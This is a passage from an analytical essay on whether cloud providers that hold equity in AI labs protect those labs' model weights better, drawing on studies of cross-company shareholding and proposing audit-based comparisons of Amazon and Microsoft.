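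Stakes and good security could also appear together even if the stakes had no effect on security. A lab might choose the host with the best security as its main partner and only then accept that host's investment. The lab might also keep its most valuable model there, and the host would then have to spend more on security because it had more to protect.

Anthropic's spending does not match its hosts' ownership stakes. Bishop notes that more of its computing commitments go to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. SpaceX has Anthropic as a very large customer but owns no stake in it, while Amazon owns a larger stake than Google but receives a smaller share of the spending. There are only three or four such companies, too few for a researcher to separate the effect of having a large customer from the effect of owning a stake.

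### Studies of companies that own part of a trading partner

Companies in other industries have long bought shares in their suppliers and customers, which gives researchers much larger samples. *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships* (Allen and Phillips, 2000) examined 402 cases between 1980 and 1991 in which one US company bought at least 5 percent of another and kept the shares for two years or more. The sample excludes purchases by banks, insurers and other financial investors, as well as purchases that soon led to a merger. In 150 of these cases, the two companies also had a business relationship, such as a supply agreement or a joint project.

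Allen and Phillips found that when one company bought a stake in another, the partly owned company's share price rose on average at the announcement, and it rose more if the two companies also did business together. Afterwards, the partly owned companies' investment and operating earnings increased relative to others in their industry. The increases were largest for companies that worked with their new shareholder, especially in research-intensive industries. An easing of cash shortages didn't explain the results. Allen and Phillips concluded that partial ownership can make it cheaper for partners to write contracts and monitor each other.

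This is some of the best evidence that equity stakes help where contracts are incomplete, and the AI industry certainly spends heavily on research. Whether the shareholder also got a board seat made no measurable difference. That is mildly encouraging for Amazon and Google, whose shares in Anthropic have no votes, because it suggests a stake can work without formal influence.

But the study's main outcomes are share prices, investment and cash flow, and the last two describe the partly owned company. It didn't measure how careful the investor was. The same measures would show whether Anthropic did well after Amazon invested, but not whether Amazon watched its own technicians more closely.

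The study also can't isolate the effect of a host's stake, because every company in the sample had a corporate shareholder. It compares stakes that came with a business relationship to stakes that didn't, but a test of hosts would have to compare business relationships with and without a stake. Some or all of the extra gain could have come from the business deal itself. Earlier studies that Allen and Phillips cite found that share prices tend to rise when companies announce joint ventures and alliances.

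The sample would not have included today's largest stakes. One of its two main sources covered holdings of at least 5 percent of a company's voting shares, and Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic. Ownership was hard to establish even for ordinary shares, since that source didn't match the companies' own filings in nearly 30 percent of cases.

Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006), in *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, came closer to the right comparison. They checked whether the customer owned shares in the supplier in more than 10,000 customer-supplier relationships. Customers were more likely to own shares when contracts were hard to write fully or when the supplier had trouble raising money elsewhere. The sizes of the stakes suggested that owning more often doesn't help beyond a certain point. Relationships also lasted significantly longer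 when the customer held a stake.

A long relationship between a lab and its host doesn't necessarily mean the host protects the lab's weights carefully. The lab may stay for years because its software runs only on that host's chips. Companies may also buy shares mainly in partners they already expect to keep, in which case the stake doesn't cause the relationship to last.

The direction of ownership also differs. In Fee and colleagues' sample, the customer owns part of the supplier. In AI, the host is the supplier, and it usually owns part of its customer, the lab. The warrant that Akamai gave Anthropic and the CoreWeave shares that OpenAI received fit the sample better, but they give the host no stake in the lab.

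Japanese carmakers have often owned part of their suppliers, and commonly lend them managers and technical help. This is closer to care than increased investment is, because the owner is working to improve its partner. A cloud host would be doing the equivalent if it sent its security engineers to fix weaknesses in a lab's own systems, but that would not show that the host takes better care of its own data centers.

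### What a proper test would need

Counting thefts would not be a practical way to tell whether hosts with a stake protect weights better. Suppose that hosts without a stake had a 20 percent yearly chance of losing a lab's weights, and hosts with a stake had a 15 percent chance. Under the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 900 host-years of data in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With three hosts in each group, collecting that data would take 300 years. Some thefts might also never be discovered.

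A test would therefore have to measure effort or the quality of protection. The most useful data would be each host's yearly security spending on each lab it serves, split into what the host paid itself and what it charged the lab. Without that split, a researcher might miss the effect of a stake, because the stake could change who pays without changing the total. Other useful measures would be how quickly the host fixes known weaknesses, how thoroughly it vets technicians, and how often hired testers break in.

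Amazon and Microsoft are good cases for such a test because each hosts both labs but has a large stake in only one.

| | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, or 23.6% counting all its notes | Roughly 2% to 6% |
| Microsoft | About 0.1%, perhaps more | Probably about 23% |

Suppose an auditor scored how well each cloud provider protects each lab's weights, out of 100. Amazon might score 80 for Anthropic and 74 for OpenAI, while Microsoft scored 70 for Anthropic and 72 for OpenAI. Amazon would favor Anthropic by 6 points and Microsoft would favor OpenAI by 2. Adding the two gives 8 points in the direction expected if equity stakes affect protection. Amazon's higher scores overall would not change this total, nor would one lab demanding more protection than the other from both providers, because both differences cancel out.

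Comparing how one host protects two labs would not fully isolate the effect of its equity stakes. Amazon is Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019, so each host's larger stake is also in the lab it knows best. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models gives it another reason, besides its stake, to protect them. Two labs in the same building share its guards and cameras, so any difference in protection would have to appear in measures a host can apply to one customer at a time, such as dedicated staff or stricter limits on outgoing data.

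Comparing a host's behavior before and after it invests could help with the first problem. Amazon agreed to host OpenAI in November 2025 and announced its investment the following February, so a researcher could check whether Amazon's protection of OpenAI changed after the investment. But OpenAI also expanded its cloud contract at that time, which could have caused the same change. A comparison with CoreWeave, which serves OpenAI but has no known stake in it, might show how much of any increase in protection came from growing threats that affected every host.

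Changes in a stake's value may be more informative than new purchases. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June 2026, according to Bishop, and at $238.7 billion three months later. A theft that cut the stake's value by a tenth would have cost Amazon about $4.8 billion more in September than in June. If ownership affects Amazon's incentive to prevent theft, its own spending on protecting Anthropic should eventually have risen, even if its contract with the lab didn't change.

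The IPO provides a check on that result. Amazon converted some of its notes then, which raised its percentage of the shares but hardly changed what it would lose from a theft. If spending jumped after the conversion, the cause would probably be something else, such as the public attention that came with the listing.

The hosts could supply most of these figures, though they may not track security spending separately for each customer. They have little reason to publish them, because detailed budgets and test results could help an attacker. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence, using an order like the one behind the FTC's partnership study to request security spending by customer and the dates when it changed.
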